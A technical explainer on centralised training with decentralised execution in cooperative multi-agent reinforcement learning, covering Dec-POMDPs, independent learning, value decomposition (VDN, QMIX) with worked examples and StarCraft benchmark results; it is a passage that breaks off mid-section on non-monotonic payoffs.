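# Centralised training with decentralised execution, and why learned coordination is hard to inspect

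## Teams that train together and act separately

Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) trains a team of artificial agents, such as robots, drones or the units in a computer game, to work together on one task. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use information about the whole team and its surroundings. Once trained, each agent acts only on what it has itself observed, and no central controller tells it what to do. CTDE is an approach to multi-agent reinforcement learning, and Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls it by far the most popular one.

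### Learning with one agent

Reinforcement learning is trial and error with a score. At each time step an agent takes an action, the environment changes in response, and the learning algorithm receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its situation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, usually with a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less:

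G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away adds 8.1 to the return.

The action-value Q(s, a) is the return to expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and follows its policy from then on. Accurate action-values for the best policy are all an agent needs, since it can just pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning builds these values up from experience. After every step it moves the old estimate some way towards the reward that came in plus the discounted value of the best next action:

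Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next situation, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the original method's table with a neural network. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy's parameters directly to raise the return. Many also train a second network, the critic, to estimate values.

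### The team's problem

The usual model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. An example from Kraemer and Banerjee (2013), in *Rehearsal Based Multi-agent Reinforcment Learning of Decentralized Plans*, has all the parts. Two small robots must end up facing each other, and both must know that they do. Each robot can turn left, emit an infrared signal, do nothing, or declare "done". A robot picks up its partner's signal only if the two already face each other, and if both emit at once the signals interfere and neither robot picks up anything. In Dec-POMDP terms:

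- The global state s is the full description of the environment, here the headings of both robots. Neither robot has access to it.
- Agent i receives a local observation o_i at each step, here "signal" or "no signal".
- The local history h_i is the sequence of agent i's own actions and observations so far.
- The joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) is what all the agents do at the same step. Fixed probabilities link the state and the joint action to the next state and to the observations that follow.
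- The shared reward r is one number for the whole team, and it depends on the state and the joint action. The robots earn a large bonus if both declare "done" while facing each other. They pay an equally large penalty if they declare in any other state, or if only one of them declares. Every other action costs 1.

A complete definition also fixes how the initial state comes about and how long the task lasts. The solution is a joint policy, meaning one local policy per agent:

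π(a | h) = π_1(a_1 | h_1) × … × π_n(a_n | h_n)

The multiplication matters. Given the histories, no agent's choice can depend on what a teammate has seen or is choosing at that moment.

The policies take whole histories as input because a single observation often gives almost no information. If a robot gets "no signal", the two robots may be misaligned, the partner may not have emitted, or both may have emitted together. Only a sequence of actions and observations can distinguish these cases. Amato warns that policies that react only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) point out in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that even agents that could freely pool all their observations would still not know the true state. Agents that cannot pool them have the further problem of lacking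 any shared signal to coordinate on.

The number of possible joint actions also grows quickly, and the number of joint policies grows faster still. Five agents with ten actions each have 10⁵ = 100,000 joint actions at every step, and a sixth agent makes it a million. If two agents act for three steps, with two actions and two possible observations each, each agent can meet 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories. Each agent therefore has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and the team has 128² = 16,384. A fourth step gives each agent 15 histories and the team over a billion joint policies. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the best joint policy grows doubly exponentially, whereas for one agent that can observe the full state it grows only polynomially.

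### Who may know what

Multi-agent methods fall into three regimes, which differ in the information they allow during training and in use.

| Regime | What the learning algorithm has in training | What an agent's action can depend on in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central control | All agents' histories, actions and observations, and the shared reward | All agents' histories, pooled in one controller |
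| Independent learning | For each agent separately, its own history, action and observation, and the shared reward | That agent's local history |
| CTDE | All agents' histories, actions and observations, the shared reward, and often the global state | That agent's local history |

The reward appears only in the training column because the algorithm uses it to judge policies, and a trained agent can run without it.

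Central control treats the team as one agent with a huge set of actions. It can reach the best results of the three, but it needs fast, reliable communication for as long as the team operates, and the controller is a single point of failure. Independent learning is the only option when there is no separate training phase, for instance when robots must learn on the job. CTDE needs a separate training phase, but afterwards the agents don't need to communicate with one another.

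Amato says CTDE has no formal definition, and counts any method that uses something in training that is unavailable during execution. This includes parameter sharing, a very common shortcut in which all agents use one network trained on every agent's experience. The agents can still behave differently because their histories differ and the network often gets an agent number as an extra input. Some well-known "independent" methods share parameters in their standard implementations, so the label is not always a reliable guide to how a team was trained.

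### What goes wrong when agents learn alone

Independent Q-learning is the standard baseline, and it is about as simple as a multi-agent method can be. Each agent runs ordinary Q-learning on its own local history and treats its teammates as part of the environment:

Q_i(h_i, a_i) ← Q_i(h_i, a_i) + α [ r + γ max Q_i(h_i′, a_i′) − Q_i(h_i, a_i) ]

Everything in this formula is local except r, which depends on what every agent did. The value that agent i learns is therefore an average over what its teammates did while it collected its data. Because the teammates are also learning, this average keeps changing. This problem is called non-stationarity, and it would not arise if the teammates' policies were fixed.

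The two robots show how much damage this can do. Suppose they are facing each other, and the reward is 10 for a successful double "done", −10 for a failed declaration and −1 for a step in which neither declares. If we count only the immediate reward and the partner declares with probability p, declaring is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, and waiting is worth −10p − (1 − p). Early in training the partner picks among its four actions at random, so p = 0.25. Declaring is then worth −5 and waiting −3.25, so the robot learns to wait when both should declare. If the partner came to declare half the time, declaring would be worth 0 and waiting −5.5, so the ranking would flip even though the task had not changed. The break-even point is p = 9/29, or about 0.31. Since both robots start at 0.25, both may learn to wait, which lowers p and makes waiting look even better.

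An algorithm that records both agents' actions can store 10 for the pair (done, done) and −10 for (done, wait) instead of this average, and those values stay correct however the partner's habits change.

The other difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out how much each agent's action contributed to the shared reward. If one robot rightly declares "done" and the other hesitates, both receive −10, and the learning algorithm cannot use that number to identify which robot was right. With twenty agents, it is even harder to separate one agent's effect on the reward from the effects of the other nineteen. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, describe two symptoms. One is spurious reward, where an agent gets credit for something a teammate did out of its sight. The other is the "lazy agent", which stops learning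 because a teammate has already become useful and the agent's own experiments tend to lower the team's score. They found these problems under both fully centralised and independent learning, so extra information does not by itself solve credit assignment.

Researchers have tried to fix independent Q-learning while keeping the learners independent, mostly by making the agents optimistic. Hysteretic Q-learning uses a larger learning rate when results are better than expected than when they are worse, because a bad result may only mean that a teammate was exploring. A more extreme version ignores worse-than-expected results altogether. It provably finds the best policy if every agent observes the full state, the environment involves no chance, and the agents have a rule for settling ties between equally good policies. When chance is involved, an agent can't tell luck from good teamwork, so it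 overrates risky actions.

Independent learning still often performs well. With policy-gradient methods, if all agents update at the same time on the same experience, their separate updates add up to the update a joint learner would make, so under mild assumptions the team reaches at least a local optimum. Independent Q-learning has no comparable guarantee. Amato concludes that central information helps less than many people assume, and that too much of it can hurt performance.

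### From planning to deep learning

The idea behind CTDE predates the name. In the 1950s, economists studying teams worked out a solution for the whole team and then gave each member a part. Research on Dec-POMDPs adopted this approach in the 2000s. In a paper that first appeared in 2008, Oliehoek and colleagues assume that a planner with the complete model computes the joint policy offline and distributes the plans, and that each agent then follows its own plan using its own history. This is planning rather than learning, because the planner knows all the probabilities in advance.

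Kraemer and Banerjee carried the arrangement over to learning, where nobody supplies the model. Their comparison is with actors, who rehearse with prompters and feedback that they will not have on stage. The two robots could train in a laboratory, with an overhead camera that reports both headings and the partner's last action. In the field, a third robot would have to follow them around with a camera, which is harder than the original task. Their algorithm first learns values as if this extra information would always be available. It then learns how likely each hidden state s and each partner action b is, given an agent's local history, and averages the extra information away:

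Q(h, a) = Σ P(s, b | h) Q(s, h, a, b)

The sum runs over all s and b, so the result depends only on information the agent will have during execution. In their later article *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Rehearsal for Decentralized Planning*, Kraemer and Banerjee (2016) proved a weak form of convergence under certain conditions and reported near-optimal results on many of the small benchmark problems of the time. They also conceded that their policy representation scaled less well than a rival method's.

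A central controller can let one agent's action depend on what another agent has seen, and a controller that does this cannot be split into separate policies that behave the same way. Amato counts the possible joint policies for four agents with four actions and five observations each over ten steps. The number of decentralised policies has about 23.5 million digits and the number of centralised ones has about 2 × 10²⁸ digits, so nearly all centralised policies have no decentralised equivalent. Deep-learning methods developed for such teams from 2017 onwards therefore train separate policies from the start. Value decomposition (VDN, QMIX) combines per-agent scores into a team value, while centralised critics (COMA, MADDPG, MAPPO) use global information to evaluate the separate policies.

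### Where researchers test these teams

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), one of a handful of simulated environments that recur throughout the literature, uses small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. Each unit on one side is a separate agent with a limited view, and the team has to destroy all the enemy units, which the game's built-in AI controls. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, presented SMAC as a testbed made for CTDE, in contrast to playing the full game under central control. The original battles hid rather little from the agents, and a later version, SMACv2, adds randomness and restricts what they can observe.

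Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The team must play its cards in the right order, using a limited supply of hints. A good player therefore has to work out why a partner gave one hint rather than another.

Particle worlds are simple two-dimensional simulations in which agents appear as moving discs. In typical tasks, the agents spread out to cover a set of landmarks, chase a faster target, or guide a teammate by sending messages. These simulations run quickly and are easy to watch, so they are popular for first experiments.

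Google Research Football is a simulated football match with realistic ball physics. Agents control individual players, either in short set pieces such as an attack on the goalkeeper or in a full game. Goals are rare, so the reward gives agents little information about which pass or run helped.

Results from such benchmarks warrant some caution. Amato cites a review of 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning, which found that most used a single environment and that a third reported no measure of uncertainty. Scores for the same algorithm on the same SMAC battles also differed substantially between papers.

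### Where CTDE is in use or under discussion

Transport is one of the main proposed uses of CTDE. Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, call CTDE the dominant model in current research and consider it especially useful for autonomous vehicles, robot swarms and groups of drones. They also list the gap between simulation and reality among the problems that still hold back deployment, and that gap can affect CTDE whenever training takes place in a simulator. Amato also lists warehouse robots, traffic signals and power systems as applications of cooperative multi-agent learning in general, but does not say how much of that work uses CTDE.

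More recently, researchers have used this approach to train language models as a team. In work from 2026 that Amato describes, each model's prompt is its local observation, its complete response is one action, and all the models share a reward. A critic given every model's history made little difference on short tasks with frequent rewards, but on long tasks with rare rewards it did considerably better than critics given only one model's.

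## Adding up per-agent values: VDN

Value-decomposition networks (VDN) split the team's value into one term per agent and assume that the terms add up. Sunehag and colleagues introduced the method, which is the simplest form of value decomposition. Each agent has a neural network with a memory, which takes in the agent's local history and produces a score for each of its actions. The joint action-value is the sum of the scores for the actions the agents take:

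Q_tot(h, a) = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n)

The scores Q_i are known as utilities. Baisero, Liu and colleagues (2025) use this word in *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* because the scores only rank an agent's actions and are not trained to estimate expected reward.

### From one team reward to separate utilities

Training is Q-learning on the sum. The algorithm takes a recorded step, adds up the utilities of the actions taken, and compares the total with the reward plus the discounted best total at the next step:

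y = r + γ max Q_tot(h′, a′)

δ = y − Q_tot(h, a)

It then adjusts all the networks to make δ² smaller. The sum weights every utility equally, so every agent's network receives the same error δ. If two agents' utilities are 2 and 1 and the target y is 5, the error is 2, and the algorithm adjusts both networks to raise their utilities, whichever agent earned the reward. The algorithm never receives a separate reward for any agent, and it doesn't use the global state. VDN counts as CTDE because computing δ requires all the agents' utilities at once.

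VDN learns to assign credit through repetition. Suppose the team gets 5 points whenever an agent drops off an item, and agent 2 is about to do so while agent 1 wanders elsewhere. At first both utilities rise. But the 5 points reliably follow when agent 2's history shows it carrying an item next to the drop point, and they are unrelated to what agent 1 sees. Over many such steps, agent 2's utility comes to predict the reward, δ shrinks towards zero, and agent 1's utility stops changing. An independent learner in agent 1's place would keep receiving 5 points that it couldn't predict from what it sees.

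The sum equals the true joint value only in special cases. If the reward is a sum of parts, each depending on one agent's observation and action, then the expected return splits into the same parts. Even then, agent 1's part of the return may depend on agent 2's later actions, such as blocking a corridor, while agent 1's utility is computed only from agent 1's history.

After training, each agent takes the action with its own highest utility. This also maximises the sum, because each term depends on only one agent's action. For any joint action,

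Q_1(h_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, a_n) ≤ max Q_1(h_1, ·) + … + max Q_n(h_n, ·)

and the team reaches the right-hand side when every agent takes its own best action. A central controller that searched all the combinations could not find a higher total. Researchers call this property Individual-Global-Max (IGM). It makes training cheaper too, since for five agents with ten actions each the algorithm can find the best next total from 50 utilities instead of 100,000 joint values. IGM is only a promise about Q_tot as the networks have learned it, though. If Q_tot is wrong about the task, the agents will agree perfectly on a bad joint action.

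### Lazy agents

Sunehag and colleagues illustrate the lazy agent with a two-player football team whose shared reward is the number of goals. Suppose one player has become the better scorer. The weaker player's shots have worse results on average than its teammate's, so it learns not to shoot. It then gets no practice and stays weak. The team may still score well, so the problem is easy to miss when looking only at the reward.

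VDN weakens this effect by giving each agent its own term to learn, but does not remove it. In one of the tests described below, training VDN agents with separate networks still produced a lazy agent.

Parameter sharing, which Sunehag and colleagues call weight sharing, is a more direct remedy. If all agents use the same network and no identifier, swapping two agents' histories swaps their actions, a property the paper calls agent invariance. One agent then cannot be skilled while the other is idle in the same situation, because both have learned the same things. However, the agents also cannot specialise. Adding an identifier to the input allows them to, but they are then guaranteed to behave alike only if they are given the same role.

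The problem has since appeared in teams of language models. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) examines ReMA, a system that trains a "meta-thinking" agent to direct the work and a reasoning agent to carry it out. The reasoning agent often produced blanks at intermediate steps, leaving the work to its partner, and the pair then got the answer wrong. To measure laziness, the researchers suppressed later steps' attention to an earlier step and checked how much the later reasoning changed. The reasoning agent contributed much less than its partner after training, and the imbalance was worse than in the untrained pair. ReMA does not use VDN, so this is evidence about joint training in general.

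### Tests on small grids

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on three two-agent games set in two-dimensional mazes. Each agent could see only two squares to either side and four squares ahead, and many places in the maze looked the same.

| Game | What the agents must do | Team reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | Reach goals at opposite ends of the map; if they meet in a corridor, one has to back out | 1 for each agent that reaches its goal |
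| Fetch | Carry items from the far side to a drop point near the start, ideally taking turns | 3 for a pick-up, 5 for a drop-off |
| Checkers | Eat apples that lie behind a wall of lemons | For one agent, 10 per apple and −10 per lemon; for the other, 1 and −1 |

The seven tasks were Checkers and three maps each of Switch and Fetch (open, one corridor and two corridors). The researchers compared nine architectures. One was a pair of independent learners. Two were centralised, one choosing directly among all the joint actions and one using a value decomposition inside the central network. The other six were VDN teams, starting with the plain version and adding shared weights, role identifiers and channels between the agents' networks. They trained each architecture ten times on each task, for 50,000 episodes.

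Every VDN team did much better on average than the independent learners and the centralised agents. The next best was the centralised agent with a decomposition, which beat the other centralised agent and the independent learners. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the decomposition, and that letting each utility depend on a small local input helped further.

The effect of weight sharing depended on the task. It helped most on Fetch with one corridor, where the plain VDN team had produced its lazy agent. With shared weights and role identifiers, the team learned this task perfectly. In Switch, adding identifiers worked better than sharing alone, especially with a single corridor, where two identical agents have trouble deciding which should give way. Sharing hurt performance in Checkers, where one agent's rewards are ten times the other's, so a single network has to produce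 values on two very different scales.

The channels made learning more complex, but they were very useful in Checkers, the task designed to test them. They pass on what the partner has observed, so a team that relies on them does not act on local histories alone.

The results are clear, but the problems were small. All the teams had two members, and the paper leaves larger teams to future work. It also doesn't explain mathematically what the utilities converge to.

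### What each utility measures

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, supplied that explanation for an idealised VDN. Their version works in rounds. It computes the target y for every joint action in a fixed set of data, then finds the utilities whose sum fits those targets with the smallest squared error, and repeats. If every agent observes the full state s, the best-fitting utility after each round is

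Q_i(s, a_i) = E[ y(s, a) | a_i ] − ((n − 1)/n) · E[ y(s, a) ]

plus an offset for each agent that cancels out in the sum. The first term is the average target when agent i takes action a_i, taken over whatever its teammates did in the data. The second is the average over everything the team did, scaled by (n − 1)/n.

The formula needs two assumptions. The agents must have chosen their actions independently of one another when the data were collected, and every action must have had some chance of being chosen. Each agent's current observation must also be enough to identify the state, although different agents may observe it through different noise. Wang and colleagues show that without either assumption, a formula for VDN would also solve a broad class of least-squares problems that have no known formula. They argue that StarCraft battles come close to meeting the second assumption, since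 the units can see most of the field. The mazes above don't meet it. Training also tends to violate the first assumption, because the algorithm usually learns from stored experience collected under past policies. Actions that were independent under each policy are no longer independent once the policies are mixed.

Wang and colleagues interpret the formula as counterfactual credit assignment. The overall average represents what the team would get if agent i behaved as usual, and the utility compares this with what the team gets when agent i takes a particular action. COMA, which uses a centralised critic, makes a similar comparison explicitly, whereas in VDN it results from fitting a sum.

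The factor (n − 1)/n keeps the sum of the utilities at the right level. If every joint action of a four-agent team has a target of 8, each utility is 8 − ¾ × 8 = 2, and the four add up to 8. Subtracting the full average would make every utility 0. Q-learning needs the correct total because it uses Q_tot to compute its own targets. The error would be harmless in a policy-gradient method, which depends only on how actions compare with one another.

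The second term is the same for all of an agent's actions, so it cannot change their ranking. The first term alone determines the ranking, and in a single-step task it equals the average that an independent Q-learner would compute. The two robots that must both declare "done" would therefore learn to wait under VDN, as they would under independent learning. VDN's advantage over independent learning in the mazes must then come from what this simple case leaves out: targets that span many steps, partial views, and updates with less noise from the partner's behaviour.

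### Payoffs that do not add up

A small game from Rashid and colleagues shows what a sum cannot represent. Two agents each choose A or B, and the team's payoff is 0 if both choose A, 1 if they differ and 8 if both choose B. Suppose the data contain all four combinations equally often. An agent's average payoff is then (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for A and (1 + 8)/2 = 4.5 for B, and the overall average is 2.5. With n = 2, the formula subtracts half of that, or 1.25:

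Q_i(A) = 0.5 − 1.25 = −0.75

Q_i(B) = 4.5 − 1.25 = 3.25

| Joint action | True payoff | VDN's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 |
| A, B or B, A | 1 | 2.5 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.5 |

Every entry is off by 1.5. In any table built by addition, the values of (A, A) and (B, B) must have the same total as those of (A, B) and (B, A), but here the true totals are 8 and 2. This gap of 6 measures how much the agents' choices interact, and the best fit spreads it evenly over the four entries.

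For two agents with two actions each, the formula implies that VDN undervalues the joint action (B, B) by q² times the gap, where q is the probability that each agent picks A in the data. With q = ½ and a gap of 6, this is 6/4 = 1.5.

In a single round of this game, the error doesn't change the agents' choices, since both still prefer B. It matters once another decision depends on the game's estimated value. Rashid and colleagues therefore add a step before the game, in which agent 1 alone decides what happens next. If it chooses A, the team gets 7 whatever the agents do afterwards. If it chooses B, they play the game above, which is worth 8 if they play it well. With a discount factor of 0.99, VDN should value agent 1's choice of A at 0.99 × 7 = 6.93 and its choice of B at 0.99 × 6.5 = 6.44, so it should choose A, even though B is worth 0.99 × 8 = 7.92.

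Trained networks did just that. Rashid and colleagues compared VDN with QMIX, which replaces the sum with a more flexible function that still rises whenever an agent's utility rises. Both agents acted entirely at random during training, so the training data covered every outcome and each method was limited only by the values it could represent.

| Learned value | VDN | QMIX | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
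| Agent 1 chooses A at the first step | 6.94 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Agent 1 chooses B at the first step | about 6.35 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| Both choose B in the second game | 6.51 | 8.00 | 8 |
| Reward the trained team obtains | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The learned 6.51 is almost exactly the 6.5 that the formula predicts. Independent Q-learning also ended up with 7, and so did a version of VDN with an added term that depends on the global state. The added term does not help because it shifts the values of all joint actions in a state by the same amount, so it does not capture the interaction between the agents.

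The weakness also appears outside this example, whose payoffs were chosen to show it. Rashid and colleagues generated one-step games for two to four agents, with a best payoff of 10 and the others drawn at random between 0 and 10. VDN's estimate of the best payoff was clearly less accurate than QMIX's. Baisero and colleagues address the limitation by adding a small trainable layer on top of the sum. This improved on VDN in SMACv2 and in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where agents cook together.

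### When the values run away

VDN can do worse than undervalue a good option. Wang and colleagues constructed a task with two agents, two actions and two states in which VDN's values grow without limit. In the good state, the team earns 1 if both agents take action 1 and nothing otherwise. The team stays in the good state unless both agents take action 2, which sends it to a dead end with no rewards. The best policy is for both agents to keep taking action 1, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 when γ = 0.9.

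Let V be the current estimate for the good state, and take the dead end as worth 0. The targets are 1 + γV if both agents take action 1, γV if they differ, and 0 if both take action 2. Under uniform data, the formula gives action 1 a utility of ⅜ + ⅝γV. Two of these make up the new estimate:

new V = ¾ + (5γ/4) V

Ordinary Q-learning on joint actions would update V to 1 + γV, which settles at 10 when γ = 0.9. Here V is multiplied by 5γ/4 each round, which exceeds 1 when γ is above 4/5. Discount factors of 0.95 or 0.99 are normal in practice, so this condition is easily met. With γ = 0.9 and a start at 0, the estimate passes 57 after 20 rounds and 2,000 after 50. Wang and colleagues prove that the values diverge from any starting point, and VDN with real neural networks also diverged on this task.

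The cause is the same gap as before, but with the opposite sign. The gap now equals 1 − γV, which is negative once γV exceeds 1. VDN then overvalues the best joint action, the next target includes this overestimate, and the larger V widens the gap again.

The remedy is to make q² small. Suppose the agents collect data by mostly taking action 1 and acting at random only 10% of the time. Each then takes action 2 with probability q = 0.05, so q² falls from 0.25 to 0.0025. The multiplier drops from 1.125 to about 0.902, and the estimate settles near 10.2. The same approach helps in the payoff game. If both agents choose B 95% of the time, VDN values (B, B) at 7.985, which is easily enough to make the second game worth entering. The fit gets worse for (A, A), which VDN now values at about −5.4 instead of 0, but the team rarely chooses it. Data that come from the team's current policy, or nearly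 so, are called on-policy. Training on such data makes VDN more accurate for the joint actions the team uses often, at the expense of the others.

Normal training moves in this direction by itself. In their StarCraft experiments, Rashid and colleagues reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps. Offline training from a fixed recording has no such correction. Wang and colleagues recorded VDN teams training on nine StarCraft battles, then trained new teams from the recordings alone. VDN did poorly, while two methods that combine utilities less restrictively did much better on the same data.

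The source of the data matters for other decompositions too. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies mixing functions that are not built to guarantee IGM. When trained on uniformly random actions, these can settle on utilities that fit every payoff perfectly but still lead the agents to choose the wrong actions. With nearly greedy exploration, such solutions become unstable, and only those consistent with IGM can persist.

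The guarantee for VDN is weaker. Wang and colleagues prove that if the best policy is unique and exploration is rare enough, there is a region around the correct solution where the values stay once they are in it. They don't prove that training will reach that region. Suppose the two robots have both learned to wait, and act at random 10% of the time, so that each declares "done" with a probability of 0.025. Counting just the immediate reward, VDN then values waiting together at −1.02, close to the true −1, but values declaring together at −17.6, when it would earn 10. These values are stable and are accurate for what the robots normally do, and the robots keep waiting.

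## Monotonic mixing: QMIX and its successors

QMIX keeps VDN's per-agent utilities but combines them with a trained function, the mixing network, instead of adding them up. Rashid and colleagues require that Q_tot never fall when an agent's utility rises, so each agent can still choose its action alone. The mixing network can represent many payoffs that a sum cannot. Much of the later work on value decomposition concerns the payoffs that QMIX still cannot represent.

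### The IGM condition

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, gave IGM its formal definition. A set of utilities satisfies it for Q_tot if, for every combination of local histories,

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = ( argmax Q_1(h_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(h_n, a_n) )

where argmax means the action, or joint action, with the highest value. A sum meets this condition. So does any function f that never falls when one of its inputs rises, which researchers call monotonic. To see why with two agents, start from any joint action and raise the utilities to their maximum one at a time:

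f(Q_1(a_1), Q_2(a_2)) ≤ f(max Q_1, Q_2(a_2)) ≤ f(max Q_1, max Q_2)

No joint action has a higher value than the right-hand side, and the team reaches that value when each agent takes its own best action. The same argument holds for more agents, with a longer chain of inequalities.

If f is flat in places, other joint actions can tie for the highest Q_tot even though no agent would choose its part of them. The agents' own choices still maximise Q_tot, but the two sides of the definition no longer match exactly. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, therefore assumes consistent tie-breaking.

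### Inside QMIX

The agent networks are recurrent, like VDN's. Each carries a summary of the local history from one step to the next and updates it with the latest observation and the agent's previous action. In the StarCraft experiments, the summary was 64 numbers long, and the agents shared parameters, with identifiers to distinguish them.

The mixing network takes the utilities of the chosen actions, written here as a list q, and turns them into one number:

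z = ELU( W_1(s) q + b_1(s) )

Q_tot = w_2(s) · z + b_2(s)

The weights W_1 and w_2 contain no negative numbers, while the offsets b_1 and b_2 can have either sign. ELU is a simple function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards −1, so its output always rises with its input. Every step from q to Q_tot therefore preserves the direction of a change, and Q_tot is monotonic. (The more common ReLU function turns negative inputs into zero, which could cut off the training signal to all the agents.)

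Small additional networks, called hypernetworks, take the global state s as input and produce the weights and offsets. Taking the absolute value of the weights keeps them non-negative.

QMIX feeds the state to a hypernetwork, which generates the mixing network's weights. If the state were instead fed into the mixing network alongside the utilities, the non-negative weights would mean that Q_tot could never fall as any number in the state rose. Q_tot could not, for example, be highest at a medium distance from the nearest enemy. The hypernetwork avoids this limit because only its output has to be non-negative. It can also give one agent's utility a large weight in one state and a small weight in another.

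QMIX can easily represent the payoffs of 0, 1 and 8 in the game that VDN failed on. Each agent can have a utility of 0 for A and 1 for B, and the mixing network only has to turn totals of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 8. This is why QMIX got the two-step version right.

Rashid and colleagues add that a wide enough mixing network can approximate any monotonic function. That claim seems too strong for the network they used. ELU's slope never decreases, so with a single layer of ELU units and non-negative weights, one agent's contribution never becomes less valuable as the other's utility rises. A payoff of 0 if neither agent helps, 7 if one does and 8 if both do is monotonic, but this network cannot fit it any better than a sum of the agents' utilities can.

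### One training step

1. The agents play an episode. Each takes the action with its highest utility, or sometimes a random one. The algorithm adds the states, observations, actions and rewards to a store of the latest 5,000 episodes.
2. It draws 32 stored episodes at random and runs the agent networks through them from the beginning, to rebuild the summaries of the local histories.
3. At each time step it picks out the utilities of the actions that the agents took. The hypernetworks turn the recorded state into weights, and the mixing network computes Q_tot.
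4. It computes the target y = r + γ max Q_tot(h′, a′, s′). The current agent networks pick the next actions, and an older copy of all the networks evaluates them, so that the target does not shift with every update. As in VDN, IGM makes the maximum cheap to find.
5. It adds up the squared errors (y − Q_tot)² and adjusts the agent networks and hypernetworks together to make the total smaller.

The last step also assigns credit. In VDN every utility receives the same error δ = y − Q_tot, whereas in QMIX utility i receives δ multiplied by the slope of Q_tot with respect to Q_i. If the slopes in some state are 2 and 0.5, the first agent's utility receives an error signal four times as large as the second's.

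A deployed team needs only the agent networks, so the mixing network, the hypernetworks and the stored episodes can all be discarded. Discarding them also removes the information on how much each agent's utility counted toward the joint value estimate.

The mixing network cannot make up for what an agent fails to observe. If two states look the same to an agent but call for different actions, its utilities rank its actions the same way in both, and monotonic mixing cannot reverse that ranking.

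### The StarCraft results of 2020

Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX on the 14 SMAC battles, with five training runs per battle. Averaged over all 14, the final median win rates come to 65% for QMIX, 53% for VDN and 31% for independent Q-learning. The differences between battles are more informative:

| Battle (own units against enemy units) | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | Simple script |
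| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against the same | 10% | 84% | 97% | 42% |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 49% | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 45% | 91% | 87% | 0% |
| 20 Zerglings and 4 Banelings against the same | 99% | 94% | 85% | 43% |
| 2 Colossi against 64 Zerglings | 7% | 21% | 58% | 0% |
| 27 Marines against 30 | 0% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 0% | 1% | 69% | 0% |
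| 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The script sends the whole team after the nearest enemy. QMIX did at least as well as VDN in 12 of the 14 battles, and its biggest leads came in hard battles that VDN almost never won. In three battles, no method had a final win rate above 3%. Rashid and colleagues suspect that agents did poorly in many of the hardest battles because they explored too little.

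To find out why QMIX outperformed VDN, the researchers changed one part of QMIX at a time in three battles where the gap between the two methods was large.

| Variant | How it combines utilities | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VDN-S | A plain sum plus a term that depends on the state | Better than VDN, worse than QMIX |
| QMIX-NS | Trained weights that ignore the state | Very poor in the easiest battle, better than VDN-S in the other two |
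| QMIX-Lin | One linear layer, with weights set by the state | Equal to QMIX in the easiest battle, worse in the other two |
| QMIX-2Lin | Two linear layers, with weights set by the state | Close to QMIX, slightly worse with the 2 Colossi |

QMIX-Lin and QMIX-2Lin can represent exactly the same functions, so the gap between them must come from training. A second layer makes gradient descent faster, and a separate test on random numbers showed the same effect. Rashid and colleagues also plotted the mixing functions that QMIX had learned, which were close to linear except at the end of the Colossi battles.

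A weighted sum of the agents' individual action values, with weights that depend on the state, accounts for most of QMIX's success on SMAC. Non-linear mixing, which lets QMIX solve the two-step game, made little difference on SMAC. SMAC is therefore weak evidence about how QMIX handles payoffs that can't be written as a sum of separate terms for each agent.

### When the best action depends on a teammate

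*Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that must lift a heavy object with two arms, each controlled by its own agent. The team earns R if both arms lift, loses P if only one does, and gets 0 if neither does. Each arm should therefore lift if the other lifts and stay still otherwise.

No monotonic function can represent this payoff. Doing so would require an arm's utility for lifting to be higher than its utility for staying still when the partner lifts, and lower when the partner stays still. But an arm's utilities depend only on its own history, so they cannot change with the partner's choice. Researchers call such payoffs non-monotonic.

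How much this hurts depends on the numbers and the data. If the partner stays still with probability p, lifting has the higher average payoff only if

R/P > (2p − 1)/(1 − p)

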